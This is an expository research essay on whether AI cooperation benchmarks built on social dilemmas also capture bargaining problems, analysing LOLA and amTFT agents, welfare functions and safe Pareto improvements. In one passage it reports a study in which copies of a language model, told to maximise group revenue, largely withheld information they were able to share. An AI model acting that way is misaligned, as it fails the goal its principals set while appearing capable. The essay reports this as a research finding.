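# Whether AI cooperation benchmarks measure cooperation when they contain no bargaining

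## Social dilemmas, bargaining problems and what a cooperation benchmark should measure

Cooperation benchmarks are standard tests of how well AI agents do together when their goals only partly overlap. A researcher has two or more agents play a game and scores the outcome. The agents may be small neural networks that learned by trial and error, or language models that read the rules as text. Many of these tests use social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all act selfishly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known example, there is little doubt about which choice is cooperative, so the test measures whether agents make that choice.

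Many real conflicts are instead what game theorists call bargaining problems. Two states may both prefer a treaty to no treaty, or two litigants a settlement to a trial, and still fail to agree because each side wants different terms. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) argued in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* that research on learning agents had concentrated on games with a single cooperative outcome that everyone can accept, and that methods that work in those games can fail when several such outcomes compete. If they are right, a good score on a social dilemma might be weak evidence of how an agent handles a dispute over terms.

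### Four small games

A payoff matrix lists what each player receives for every combination of choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma below, each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). The first number in each cell goes to the player who chooses the row, and the second to the player who chooses the column. The numbers come from *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a March 2021 working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues. They are negative because the traditional story is about years in prison.

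| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

The row player gains one point by defecting, whatever the column player does. Defecting gives 0 instead of −1 if the column player cooperates, and −2 instead of −3 if the column player defects. The same is true for the column player, so both defect and get −2 each, when they could have had −1 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. Mutual defection is not Pareto-optimal, because both players would do better under mutual cooperation.

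The other three games contain no temptation to cheat. Two friends want to go to a concert together, and each independently picks Bach (B) or Stravinsky (S). If they pick differently, both get nothing.

| Game | Both pick B | Both pick S | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

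In all three games both matches are equilibria, since a player who switches alone ends up with nothing, and both are Pareto-optimal. In pure coordination the friends do not care which concert they attend, but in Bach or Stravinsky (many textbooks call it Battle of the Sexes) they prefer different ones. That makes Bach or Stravinsky a bargaining problem, meaning a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players have conflicting preferences. The players' payoffs if they fail to agree, here (0, 0), are called the disagreement point.

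The symmetric version has a fairly obvious solution. The game looks the same if the two players are swapped, so neither has a better claim to their favourite concert. They can let a coin toss that both of them see decide where they go, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. Neither gains by ignoring the coin while the other obeys it. If the friends cannot see a common signal and play only once, the only equilibrium that treats them alike has each picking their own favourite with probability 3/5. They then choose the same concert 48% of the time and get 1.2 each on average. If they play many times, they can take turns instead of tossing a coin.

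In the asymmetric version, the players are no longer interchangeable. The row player can get 4 from Bach, while the column player can get at most 2 from any outcome. Perhaps they should choose the concert with the largest total payoff, or perhaps the one where the worse-off player does best. They could still toss a coin, but it is no longer obvious that giving each concert equal odds is fair.

### Four rules for choosing an agreement

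In economics, a welfare function is a rule that scores outcomes for the whole group. Stastny and colleagues list four common ones. V₁ and V₂ are the players' expected payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are their payoffs at the disagreement point. The total-payoff (or utilitarian) rule maximises V₁ + V₂. The worst-off (or egalitarian) rule maximises the smaller of the two gains, V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂. The Nash rule maximises the product of the two gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule selects the Pareto-optimal outcome where the players' gains are in the same ratio as the largest gains each could get.

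The players of the asymmetric game can also use a shared coin that comes up "Bach" with probability p. Their expected payoffs are then 2 + 2p for the row player and 2 − p for the column player. Setting p = 1 gives (4, 1), p = 0 gives (2, 2), and the values in between give every other Pareto-optimal result.

The total is 4 + p, which is largest at p = 1. The smaller of the two payoffs is 2 − p, which is largest at p = 0. The Nash product is (2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p², which peaks at p = ½. The row player can gain at most 4 and the column player at most 2, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires the row player's gain to be twice the column player's. Solving 2 + 2p = 2(2 − p) gives p = ½ again.

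| Rule | At (4, 1) | At (3, 1.5) | At (2, 2) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | Always Bach |
| Gain of the worst-off player | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Always Stravinsky |
| Nash product | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | Fair coin |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (ratio of gains; target 2) | 4 | 2 | 1 | Fair coin |

Each of these answers has a reasonable defence, but the defences rest on different ideas of what a fair rule must do. One difference is whether the units of each player's payoffs should matter. If we double the column player's payoffs, the two matches become worth (4, 2) and (2, 4). The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules still select the fair coin, but the total-payoff rule, which had selected Bach, now ranks the two matches equally, and the worst-off rule switches from Stravinsky to the coin. People who doubt that one person's payoffs can be compared with another's will therefore distrust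 the total-payoff and worst-off rules, while those who accept such comparisons may find it strange to ignore them.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree here but can differ in other cases. Having more to divide never leaves a player worse off under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but it can under the Nash rule. Removing an option that nobody would have chosen doesn't change the Nash outcome, but it can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky one. As Stastny and colleagues note in the working draft, no welfare function has all the appealing properties, and experiments on which rule people favour are inconclusive.

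Not every demand for a Pareto-optimal outcome is defensible. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game whose two equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are Pareto-optimal, but a column player who holds out for the 11 can't justify it by any impartial rule, meaning one that gives the same verdict if the players trade places. The total is lower, the inequality is greater and the worst-off player is far worse off. Normative disagreement excludes cases like this. It is a clash between agents that follow different, individually defensible rules for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Suppose one developer builds an agent on the total-payoff rule and another builds an agent on the worst-off rule. When the agents meet in the asymmetric game, one plays Bach, the other plays Stravinsky, and both get nothing, even though neither was trying to take advantage of the other.

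Such agents have nothing to disagree about in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because all four rules select mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, −2, against −3 when only one player defects and −4 when both do. With mutual defection, (−2, −2), as the disagreement point, it also gives each player a gain of 1, and no other outcome gives the worst-off player as much. Its Nash product is 1 × 1 = 1. Mixing in, with probability q, the outcome in which only the row player defects changes the gains to 1 + q and 1 − 2q, and their product, 1 − q − 2q², falls as q rises. Since the game is symmetric, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the players equal gains, and the largest equal gains available are (1, 1). Two developers with quite different ideas of fairness would therefore build agents that cooperate in this game, and a researcher who tested the agents only here could not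 find out that the ideas differ.

### Repeated dilemmas, and dilemmas with something to divide

Social dilemmas, like bargaining problems, have many cooperative equilibria when the game is repeated, as it is in most experiments. This follows from a family of results known as the folk theorem. If the players care enough about future rounds, any combination of average payoffs that the game can produce, and that gives each player more than they could guarantee alone, occurs in some equilibrium of the repeated game.

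In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can guarantee an average of at least −2 per round by always defecting. Suppose the players repeat a four-round cycle in which both cooperate for three rounds, then the row player defects while the column player cooperates. The row player averages −0.75 and the column player −1.5. The column player would prefer full cooperation, but −1.5 is better than −2, so the threat of permanent defection is enough to make a patient column player keep to the arrangement. A mirror-image arrangement favours the column player. Both arrangements are Pareto-optimal and the players rank them in opposite order, so the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma meets the definition of a bargaining problem. In a footnote to *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) says that practically every infinitely repeated mixed-motive game can be a bargaining problem in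 this basic sense.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, symmetry helps the players settle on one equilibrium. Only one Pareto-optimal arrangement gives both players the same payoff, and it is also the simplest to describe, since both cooperate every time. This makes it a focal point, an option that players expect one another to choose because it stands out. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky therefore differ in whether one equilibrium stands out to players who have never discussed the game, not in how many equilibria they have. This difference is a matter of degree, because the choice becomes less obvious when the players of a dilemma have unequal stakes or unequal power.

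A game can be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. If two fishing fleets share a lake, each gains by overfishing, which is a social dilemma. But to stop overfishing, they must also agree on how much each may catch, and they prefer different splits. Stastny and colleagues built a game with both properties by modifying a simple coin-collecting game, and they classify games separately by whether they are social dilemmas and whether they are asymmetric bargaining problems.

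Fearon thought that in nearly all international cooperation, states first bargain over which of many possible treaties to sign, and then face something like a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in enforcing it. In his model, concern for the future makes enforcement easier, because cheats have more to lose. But it can also delay agreement, because each side will live with the terms for a long time and so has a reason to hold out for better ones. Patience, the standard remedy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, might therefore help an agent on a dilemma benchmark but hurt it in the negotiation that comes before enforcement.

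### An older complaint

Social scientists worried about the Prisoner's Dilemma as a model of cooperation long before anyone tested AI agents on it. The worry rests on a distinction already present in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), by the economist Thomas Schelling. The essay sets aside the "efficiency" side of bargaining, the search for deals that help everyone, and studies the "distributional" side, where more for one means less for the other. In one example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, who sends an agent with authority to pay no more than $16,000. If the seller knows this, the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has meanwhile made a binding commitment to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both would have preferred one.

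Stastny and colleagues compare an AI system to that agent. Training fixes a tradeoff between the developer's interests and other people's, and systems from different developers may have incompatible tradeoffs.

Near the end of the essay, Schelling draws a small bargaining game with the structure of Bach or Stravinsky and another game with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whoever commits first wins the bargaining game, while the difficulty in the dilemma is that neither player can make a promise the other will believe. Schelling never mentions the Prisoner's Dilemma by name, though, or complains about its popularity. The political scientist Duncan Snidal made that complaint explicitly in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), which objected to a "mistaken tendency" to treat that one game as the whole problem of collective action. Snidal showed that coordination games behave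 differently as the number of players, the number of rounds and the distribution of power change, but wanted to supplement the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than abandon it. McAdams (2008), in *Beyond the Prisoners' Dilemma*, made the same criticism of legal scholars, finding their use of game theory "excessively focused" on the dilemma.

Adding Bach or Stravinsky to a benchmark of social dilemmas covers the conflict over outcomes but leaves out much of bargaining. Fearon called the game a minimal model of bargaining and warned that no game with two players and two moves represents it well. Real bargaining involves offers and counteroffers, often with long periods of holding out, and the parties usually do not know each other's true bottom line.

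### What a score can stand for

The underlying issue is what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers. About 78% of the articles describing the benchmarks defined what the benchmark measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid. Most of the abilities tested were composites of several smaller ones, which the reviewers advise measuring separately.

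Cooperation looks like a composite of this sort. One component is keeping to a deal when cheating would bring a larger gain, and another is settling which deal to make. The relevant kind of validity is content validity, or whether the tasks cover all the important aspects of what is being measured. The test battery in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has 38 games in eight categories. Its ten "cooperation games" include four Prisoner's Dilemmas with different payoffs, a commons dilemma over a shared resource, and a diner's dilemma in which a group splits the restaurant bill. The specification gives one best outcome for the group in each of these. The games may measure behaviour in dilemmas perfectly well, but more variants of the same dilemma will only make the measurement steadier. As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out in a survey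 of evaluation failures, a benchmark can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover.

A correlation between dilemma scores and bargaining scores across models probably wouldn't show on its own that dilemma scores carry over to bargaining. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared model rankings across 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks for different capabilities correlated with each other as strongly as benchmarks for the same capability. Two scores may rise together merely because some models are better at most things.

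Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found, over 12,000 pairings in five languages, that multiplying every payoff by the same positive number changed how often language models cooperated, although in theory it should make no difference. The effect varied with the model and the language. There is also still little evidence about whether behaviour in simplified games predicts behaviour in realistic ones, and *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) names studying this as a necessary next step for research.

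A low score is also ambiguous. It could mean either that an agent cannot cooperate or that it is not disposed to. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that developers may want to give agents cooperative dispositions, such as an aversion to inequality, as well as cooperative capabilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found that taking a model's propensities into account, as well as its capabilities, improves predictions of its performance.

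*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) is the clearest attempt to separate the two in an experiment. Ten copies of a language model played a 20-round game. Each copy needed information held by the others to complete its tasks, sharing cost nothing, and every copy was told to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by always asking for information, sharing it and submitting its work. Ten copies of OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, completed 17% as many.

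To find out why, the researchers automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request and o3 only had to ask for information and submit its work, o3 reached 95% of the maximum. When the system made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15%. Evidently o3 could do the task but was not sharing information. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the reverse pattern, with 86% when it only had to share information and 26% when it only had to ask and submit.

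The separation is imperfect. The smaller o3-mini answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game and reached 50% of the maximum, but it reached only 17% when the system made the requests for it. The automation probably changed how that model behaved, so "inclination" may be too simple a label for what the sharing condition measures. Capability and disposition are hard to separate in other settings too. *CooperBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that work in pairs, counts failure to follow through on promises as a capability gap, but another observer might call it a disposition.

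Bargaining adds a further possibility, that both agents are able to cooperate and want to, and fail anyway. Whether a researcher sees this depends on the partners. Self-play means testing an agent with partners from the same training run, or with copies of the same model. Cross-play means testing it with partners that were trained separately or are different models. In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, two copies of a total-payoff agent always meet at Bach and two copies of a worst-off agent always meet at Stravinsky, so both agents look flawless in self-play. Only cross-play between them produces the zeros. (Zeros in cross-play do not prove a disagreement about fairness, since even partners with identical interests can fail if separate training has left them with different conventions.)

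Some scoring rules would also mark down pairs that cooperate. A benchmark that grades by total payoff would give the pair at Stravinsky 4 out of a possible 5, and one that grades by the worst-off player's payoff would give the pair at Bach 1 out of 2. Stastny and colleagues avoided this by scoring each outcome under every welfare function in a chosen set, as a fraction of the best possible gain over disagreement, and keeping the highest score. With the total-payoff and worst-off rules in the set, both pairs get full marks and a mismatch gets zero. A pair that tosses a fair coin to choose between Bach and Stravinsky gets 0.9, because the coin toss doesn't maximize either the total payoff or the worst-off player's payoff.

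## Learning agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Bach or Stravinsky

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether success in social dilemmas carries over to bargaining. They used two existing methods designed to produce cooperation in social dilemmas to train agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky. After training, they paired each agent with a partner from a different training run. The agents could not talk to each other and had stopped learning when they met their new partners.

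In the paper's taxonomy, the Prisoner's Dilemma is a social dilemma but not an asymmetric bargaining problem. Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky is the reverse. When both players choose the same option, neither gains by switching, so temptation to cheat can't explain a failure in that game.

The results exist in two versions. The working draft of March 2021 lists average payoffs from 40 training runs. Stastny and colleagues presented the published paper at two workshops of the NeurIPS machine learning conference later that year. It charts normalised scores instead, and adds two gridworld games and a proposed remedy.

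### LOLA: learning that anticipates the partner's learning

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent can get by with a policy of just five numbers: the probability of cooperating in the first round, and the probability of cooperating after each of the four possible results of the previous round. Call the two agents' numbers θ₁ and θ₂, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the first agent's expected payoff over the whole game, with later rounds counting slightly less. An ordinary learner finds the small change to θ₁ that raises V₁ fastest, treating θ₂ as fixed, and makes it:

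θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁

Here δ is the step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁, the direction of steepest increase. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, found that two such learners end up defecting. Over 50 runs, the learners' average payoff was −1.98 per round, where constant mutual defection gives −2 and constant mutual cooperation gives −1.

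The ordinary learner's mistake is to treat its partner as part of the scenery, when the partner is learning too. An agent trained with learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) instead maximises the payoff it will get after the partner's next learning step, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). It assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, so that Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂, with η as the partner's step size. If the step is small, the payoff is approximately V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁. Differentiating this with respect to θ₁, while holding ∇₂V₁ fixed, gives the LOLA rule:

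θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

The last term is new. ∇₂V₁ measures how changes in the partner's policy would affect the first agent, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the first agent's policy alters the direction of the partner's policy updates. Their product pushes the first agent towards policies that teach the partner to be helpful. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one such policy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. A partner that learns against tit-for-tat finds that defecting doesn't benefit it in the long run.

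Two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in 81% of cases and averaged −1.06 per round. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), a follow-up paper, presents this as proof that, with the right learning rule, self-interested agents can reach the social optimum in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

But when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA also works only during training, because once the policies are fixed, an agent that meets a new partner has no learning to influence.

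### amTFT: tit-for-tat for longer games

To play tit-for-tat, an agent must be able to tell which moves count as defection, but in most games no single move does. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) addressed this problem in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). The designer first trains one pair of policies to cooperate, by rewarding both agents with the sum of the two payoffs, and another pair to be selfish, by rewarding each agent with only its own payoff.

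In play, the amTFT agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of its partner's gains from cheating. At every step it estimates

D = Q₂(action the partner took) − Q₂(action the cooperative policy prescribes)

where Q₂ is the partner's expected payoff from an action if both cooperate afterwards. The agent adds up these debits. When the total passes a threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then returns to cooperation. Because the account records gains and not moves, a partner who cooperates in a slightly different style goes unpunished.

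Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that cooperative policies are exchangeable, meaning that one player's policy from any cooperative pair works with the other player's policy from any other, and that every pair divides the total payoff in the same way. Without this assumption, the agents must also settle how to split the gains, which Lerer and Peysakhovich call an important question and leave aside. The assumption fails in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky because both matching outcomes have the same total payoff. In the asymmetric version, it holds as long as every designer maximises total payoff, but fails when two designers choose different objectives.

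Stastny and colleagues therefore let the designer train the cooperative policy on any welfare function. They used total payoff and an inequity-averse function, which subtracts from total payoff a penalty, weighted by β, for the gap between the players' smoothed running payoffs. If the gap were measured round by round, Bach would be worth 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, so any β above 1/3 would favour Stravinsky. According to the draft, they chose these two functions for convenience, because standard reinforcement learning can maximise either one directly. The published version also makes punishment harsher by replacing the selfish policy with one that minimises the partner's payoff.

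### Results with familiar and unfamiliar partners

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, swapping partners did little harm. According to the published paper, every LOLA pair cooperated in cross-play, and agents trained with either of the two methods typically kept cooperating with separately trained partners. (The draft plots the payoffs but gives no averages.) This is consistent with tit-for-tat, since any two agents that open with cooperation and then copy each other will cooperate throughout.

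Bach or Stravinsky went differently. These are the average payoffs per round that Stastny and colleagues give in the draft, with the row player's first:

| Training method | Same run | Separate runs, same rule | Separate runs, different rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| amTFT, total payoff | 3.97, 1.01 | 3.87, 0.97 | 0, 0 |
| amTFT, inequity-averse | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

LOLA has no explicit rule to sort by. Its agents averaged (2.69, 1.34) in self-play and (1.30, 0.70) over 40 randomly drawn cross-play pairs.

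The LOLA average payoffs show how often the agents made the same choice. If b is the share of rounds in which both chose Bach and s the share in which both chose Stravinsky, the row player gets 4b + 2s and the column player b + 2s. In self-play, b and s are each about 45%, so the agents chose differently in about 10% of rounds. In cross-play, b is 20% and s is 25%, so they chose differently in 55% of rounds, slightly more than the 50% expected if each had tossed a fair coin.

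A row player who picks Bach at random one time in three averages 1.33 whatever the column player does, and a column player who picks Bach at random two times in three averages 0.67 whatever the row player does. With an unfamiliar partner, the LOLA agents each earned about as much as they could have guaranteed by randomizing this way.

To compare games with different payoffs, the published paper uses the scoring rule whose leniency towards competing ideas of fairness came up earlier. In full, it is

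NormalizedScore(π) = max over w in W of [w(π) − w(π_d)] / [max over π′ of w(π′) − w(π_d)]

where π is the pair of policies, π_d is the outcome if cooperation fails, and W is the set of welfare functions used in that game. In Bach or Stravinsky, scores fell mildly when partners from separate runs followed the same rule and sharply when they followed different ones.

The formula does not account for who benefits, so a pair that always picks Bach scores 1 whether the column player accepts that outcome as fair or has given in. The score also depends on which payoff the researcher counts as failure. The published appendix lists the payoffs for mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma as (−3, −3), while the draft's payoff matrix has (−2, −2). If the agents played the draft's game, constant defection would score (−4 + 6)/(−2 + 6) = 0.5 instead of 0. The raw payoffs also show that LOLA pairs cooperated,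 so that finding holds, but scores in the two games may not be comparable.

### How much the mismatches prove

The amTFT zeros are the starkest result and in one way the least surprising, because the experimenters trained one agent with a rule that favours Bach and the other with a rule that favours Stravinsky. The result doesn't measure how often real developers would choose conflicting rules. The experiment does show that amTFT has no way of recovering when they conflict. When the row agent expects Bach and its partner picks Stravinsky, the partner gets 0 instead of 1, so the debit is −1. Since neither agent has gained by cheating, the account never reaches the threshold, and the agents keep failing to coordinate.

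LOLA's mismatches are better evidence in that nobody assigned them. The self-play runs clustered around three outcomes: always Bach, always Stravinsky, and taking turns. These happen to maximise total payoff, the inequity-averse welfare function and the Nash product. But LOLA contains no fairness rule, and in a game this small almost any simple pattern will be optimal under some welfare function, so the clustering doesn't show that the agents had acquired different principles.

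There is also reason to doubt that conflicting preferences caused the failure. Stastny and colleagues remark that unmodified LOLA would also fail in the symmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where every impartial welfare function recommends the same fair coin toss. The experiments did not include a pure coordination game as a control for failures caused by incompatible habits alone. The LOLA results show that agents trained separately can settle on incompatible equilibria, but not how much the conflict of interest contributed.

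The selection of runs also affects the results, probably by making the failures look smaller. According to the published appendix, amTFT agents trained on total payoff sometimes learned to meet at Stravinsky, and the experimenters discarded those runs. Had they kept them, some partners using the same rule would have failed to meet. The draft doesn't mention discarding runs, but its self-play average of 3.97 is too high to include one of these, because a single such run among 40 would have lowered the row player's average to 3.95 or less. The experimenters also tuned the training settings for good results in self-play, which could have exaggerated the failures by widening the gap between self-play and cross-play. But they did the same for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and no comparable gap appeared there.

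Each game had its own training runs, so the agents that succeeded in the Prisoner's Dilemma were not the ones that failed in Bach or Stravinsky. The evidence therefore concerns training methods, and it can't show whether a particular agent's cooperativeness transfers from one game to the other. Both methods would have passed a benchmark that used only the Prisoner's Dilemma, even with unfamiliar partners, and one that used Bach or Stravinsky only in self-play. The failure appeared only when the experimenters combined a bargaining problem with separately trained partners.

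Agents can do better with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% of the best joint result under competitive conditions, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each was paired with a copy of itself. Those models could talk to each other, whereas the LOLA and amTFT agents had to coordinate through their moves alone, using policies that had not been trained for that purpose.

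### Agents that can change their rule

In the published paper, Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to make agents flexible. They define a norm as a set of acceptable policies, together with a test for deviations and a punishment for them. A norm-adaptive policy can follow different norms depending on what has happened so far in the game.

The agent amTFT(W) uses a set of welfare functions, W, instead of a single one. It starts with one function from the set and draws again if its partner seems to be following a different one. It checks for defection and punishes only if a different function doesn't explain the partner's behavior. An agent that checked for defection first might punish a partner for having a different idea of fairness. In Bach or Stravinsky, pairs of these agents came close to the best achievable payoffs whenever their sets overlapped, and failed only when the sets had nothing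 in common.

Flexibility has a price. An agent that accepts either rule will end up at Stravinsky if its partner accepts only the inequity-averse one. The draft shows the problem with a simple protocol in which agents announce which rules they accept, and then follow a rule drawn at random from those that both announced. If there is none, each falls back on the rule that favours it. The payoffs are:

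| Row announces ↓ / Column announces → | Total payoff | Inequity-averse | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Inequity-averse** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Both** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

The row player never does better by announcing only the inequity-averse rule than by announcing both rules, and the column player never does better by announcing only total payoff. That leaves each player to choose between insisting on its favourite rule and accepting both. If both players accept both rules, they get (3, 1.5), but either could gain by insisting instead, which would give the row player 4 or the column player 2. If both insist, they get nothing. This is the game of Chicken, in which each player wants to hold firm while the other yields, and the worst outcome comes when neither yields. The protocol has moved the bargaining problem from choosing a concert to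 choosing which rules to announce.

In pure coordination, the same protocol works perfectly. Neither player cares which option they get, so accepting both is never worse than insisting on one. The clearest difference between conflicting habits and conflicting interests is that an agent loses nothing by giving up a habit, but others can exploit it if it always gives up its preference.

### What equilibrium implies for a mismatched pair

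The appendix to the published paper contains an attempt to derive this trade-off from the definition of equilibrium. Suppose player 1 trains for rule w and player 2 for rule w′. Let π^w and π^w′ be the best pairs of policies under these rules, and suppose each pair is an equilibrium. In cross-play, player 1 uses its policy from π^w and player 2 uses its policy from π^w′.

Start from π^w′ and let player 1 alone switch to its half of π^w. The result is the cross-play pair. Since π^w′ is an equilibrium, player 1 can't have gained by switching. Starting from π^w and letting player 2 switch gives the matching result for player 2:

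V₁(cross-play) ≤ V₁(π^w′) and V₂(cross-play) ≤ V₂(π^w)

In words, neither player gets more than it would have got by going along with its partner's plan.

The appendix claims something stronger, that each player gets at most the smaller of its payoffs in the two equilibria. For player 1, this would also require V₁(cross-play) ≤ V₁(π^w). But the step from π^w to the cross-play pair changes player 2's policy, and equilibrium places no limit on how much a player may gain when the other one switches. Changing one cell of the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky produces a counterexample:

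| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 3, 0.5 | 2, 2 |

Both matches are still equilibria, total payoff still selects Bach, and the worst-off rule still selects Stravinsky. If the row player follows the worst-off rule and the column player follows total payoff, they get (3, 0.5), which is worse for both than (4, 1). The appendix's bound would limit the row player to 2, the smaller of 4 and 2, but the row player gets 3.

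The stronger bound holds when each player trains for the equilibrium it prefers, because each then gets a lower payoff from its partner's preferred equilibrium than from its own. It can fail when each trains for the equilibrium the other prefers, as in the counterexample. Developers seem more likely to favour their own side, so the mistake has limited consequences.

The weaker inequality is also enough to establish the trade-off. In the original game, if a row agent plans always to meet at Bach, the column player gets 1 per round. If the agent always gave way to a column player who insisted on Stravinsky, that player would get 2 per round and have no reason to accept Bach. The plan therefore remains an equilibrium only if the agent gives way in at most half of the rounds. Similarly, a column agent that plans on Stravinsky can't let an insistent row player average more than 2 per round.

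When these two agents play each other, they can therefore get at most (2, 1). They would get this by both choosing Bach in a third of rounds, both choosing Stravinsky in another third, and choosing differently in the rest. Their average payoffs would total 3, compared with 4 or 5 in a round where their choices match. So some waste is unavoidable if neither agent is to be exploitable, but the amTFT agents got nothing, and so wasted far more than was necessary for an equilibrium.

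Equilibrium also does not prevent the worst case. The appendix describes agents that follow their own plan until the partner deviates, then always choose the action that keeps the partner's payoff low. In Bach or Stravinsky, the row player would punish by always choosing Bach and the column player by always choosing Stravinsky, so both would get nothing for the rest of the game.

### Safe Pareto improvements

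Later work has looked for ways to reduce the damage without first settling who is right. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed the safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents play that leaves every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have gone. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies such changes for players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code.

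Being able to read each other's code does not by itself prevent players from failing to coordinate. In one example, two assistants schedule a meeting. The payoffs are (3, 1) for the first slot, (1, 3) for the second and (1, 1) for the third. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and no payoff. Each player may believe that the other's program will give way to a program that always chooses its own player's favourite slot. Both players then submit programs of this kind, so the assistants choose different slots and there is no meeting.

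DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. The programs work out what their default instructions would lead to, and if the result is wasteful, each names a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs play an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they fall back on the defaults. The players might still disagree about which improvements to accept, but DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player has nothing to lose by accepting at least a minimum. This minimum gives each player the lowest payoff they receive in any Pareto-optimal outcome. Accepting it doesn't weaken a player's bargaining position, since no Pareto-optimal deal would give them less.

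In the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky with a shared coin, that minimum is (2, 1), which equals the limit derived from equilibrium. It improves on (0, 0) but falls short of every efficient agreement. The paper also shows that players may have no incentive to go beyond the minimum. Its assumptions are demanding too. Players must know each other's payoffs, their programs must be able to read code exactly, and they must expect that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate.

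Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, argue that players may refuse to commit to a coin toss in advance because each expects, or claims to expect, to win the original game, so a fair coin looks like a loss. They propose that the players instead commit to a "token game", a symbolic copy of the original with the same strategic structure but better payoffs. The players should approach the copy exactly as they would have approached the original, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

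Their conditions for two-player games rule this out for the asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky if the players can only commit to actions or to destroying some of their own payoff. Both matches are Pareto-optimal, so the payoffs for either can't change without making a player worse off. The copy must rescale each player's payoffs linearly, and a linear rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves them all unchanged, including the zeros for a mismatch.

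If the players can pay each other, an improvement exists. The copy could keep (4, 1) for Bach and raise Stravinsky to (3, 2) and a mismatch to (2, 0). The players produce (3, 2) by both going to Bach, after which the row player pays the column player 1. They produce (2, 0) by going to Bach together 40% of the time, with the column player paying the row player the 1 it earns there. A mismatch is now less bad for the row player, but the column player gains nothing in any outcome, and the two still have to choose between Bach and Stravinsky.

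## Gridworld and item-division games with bargaining added or removed

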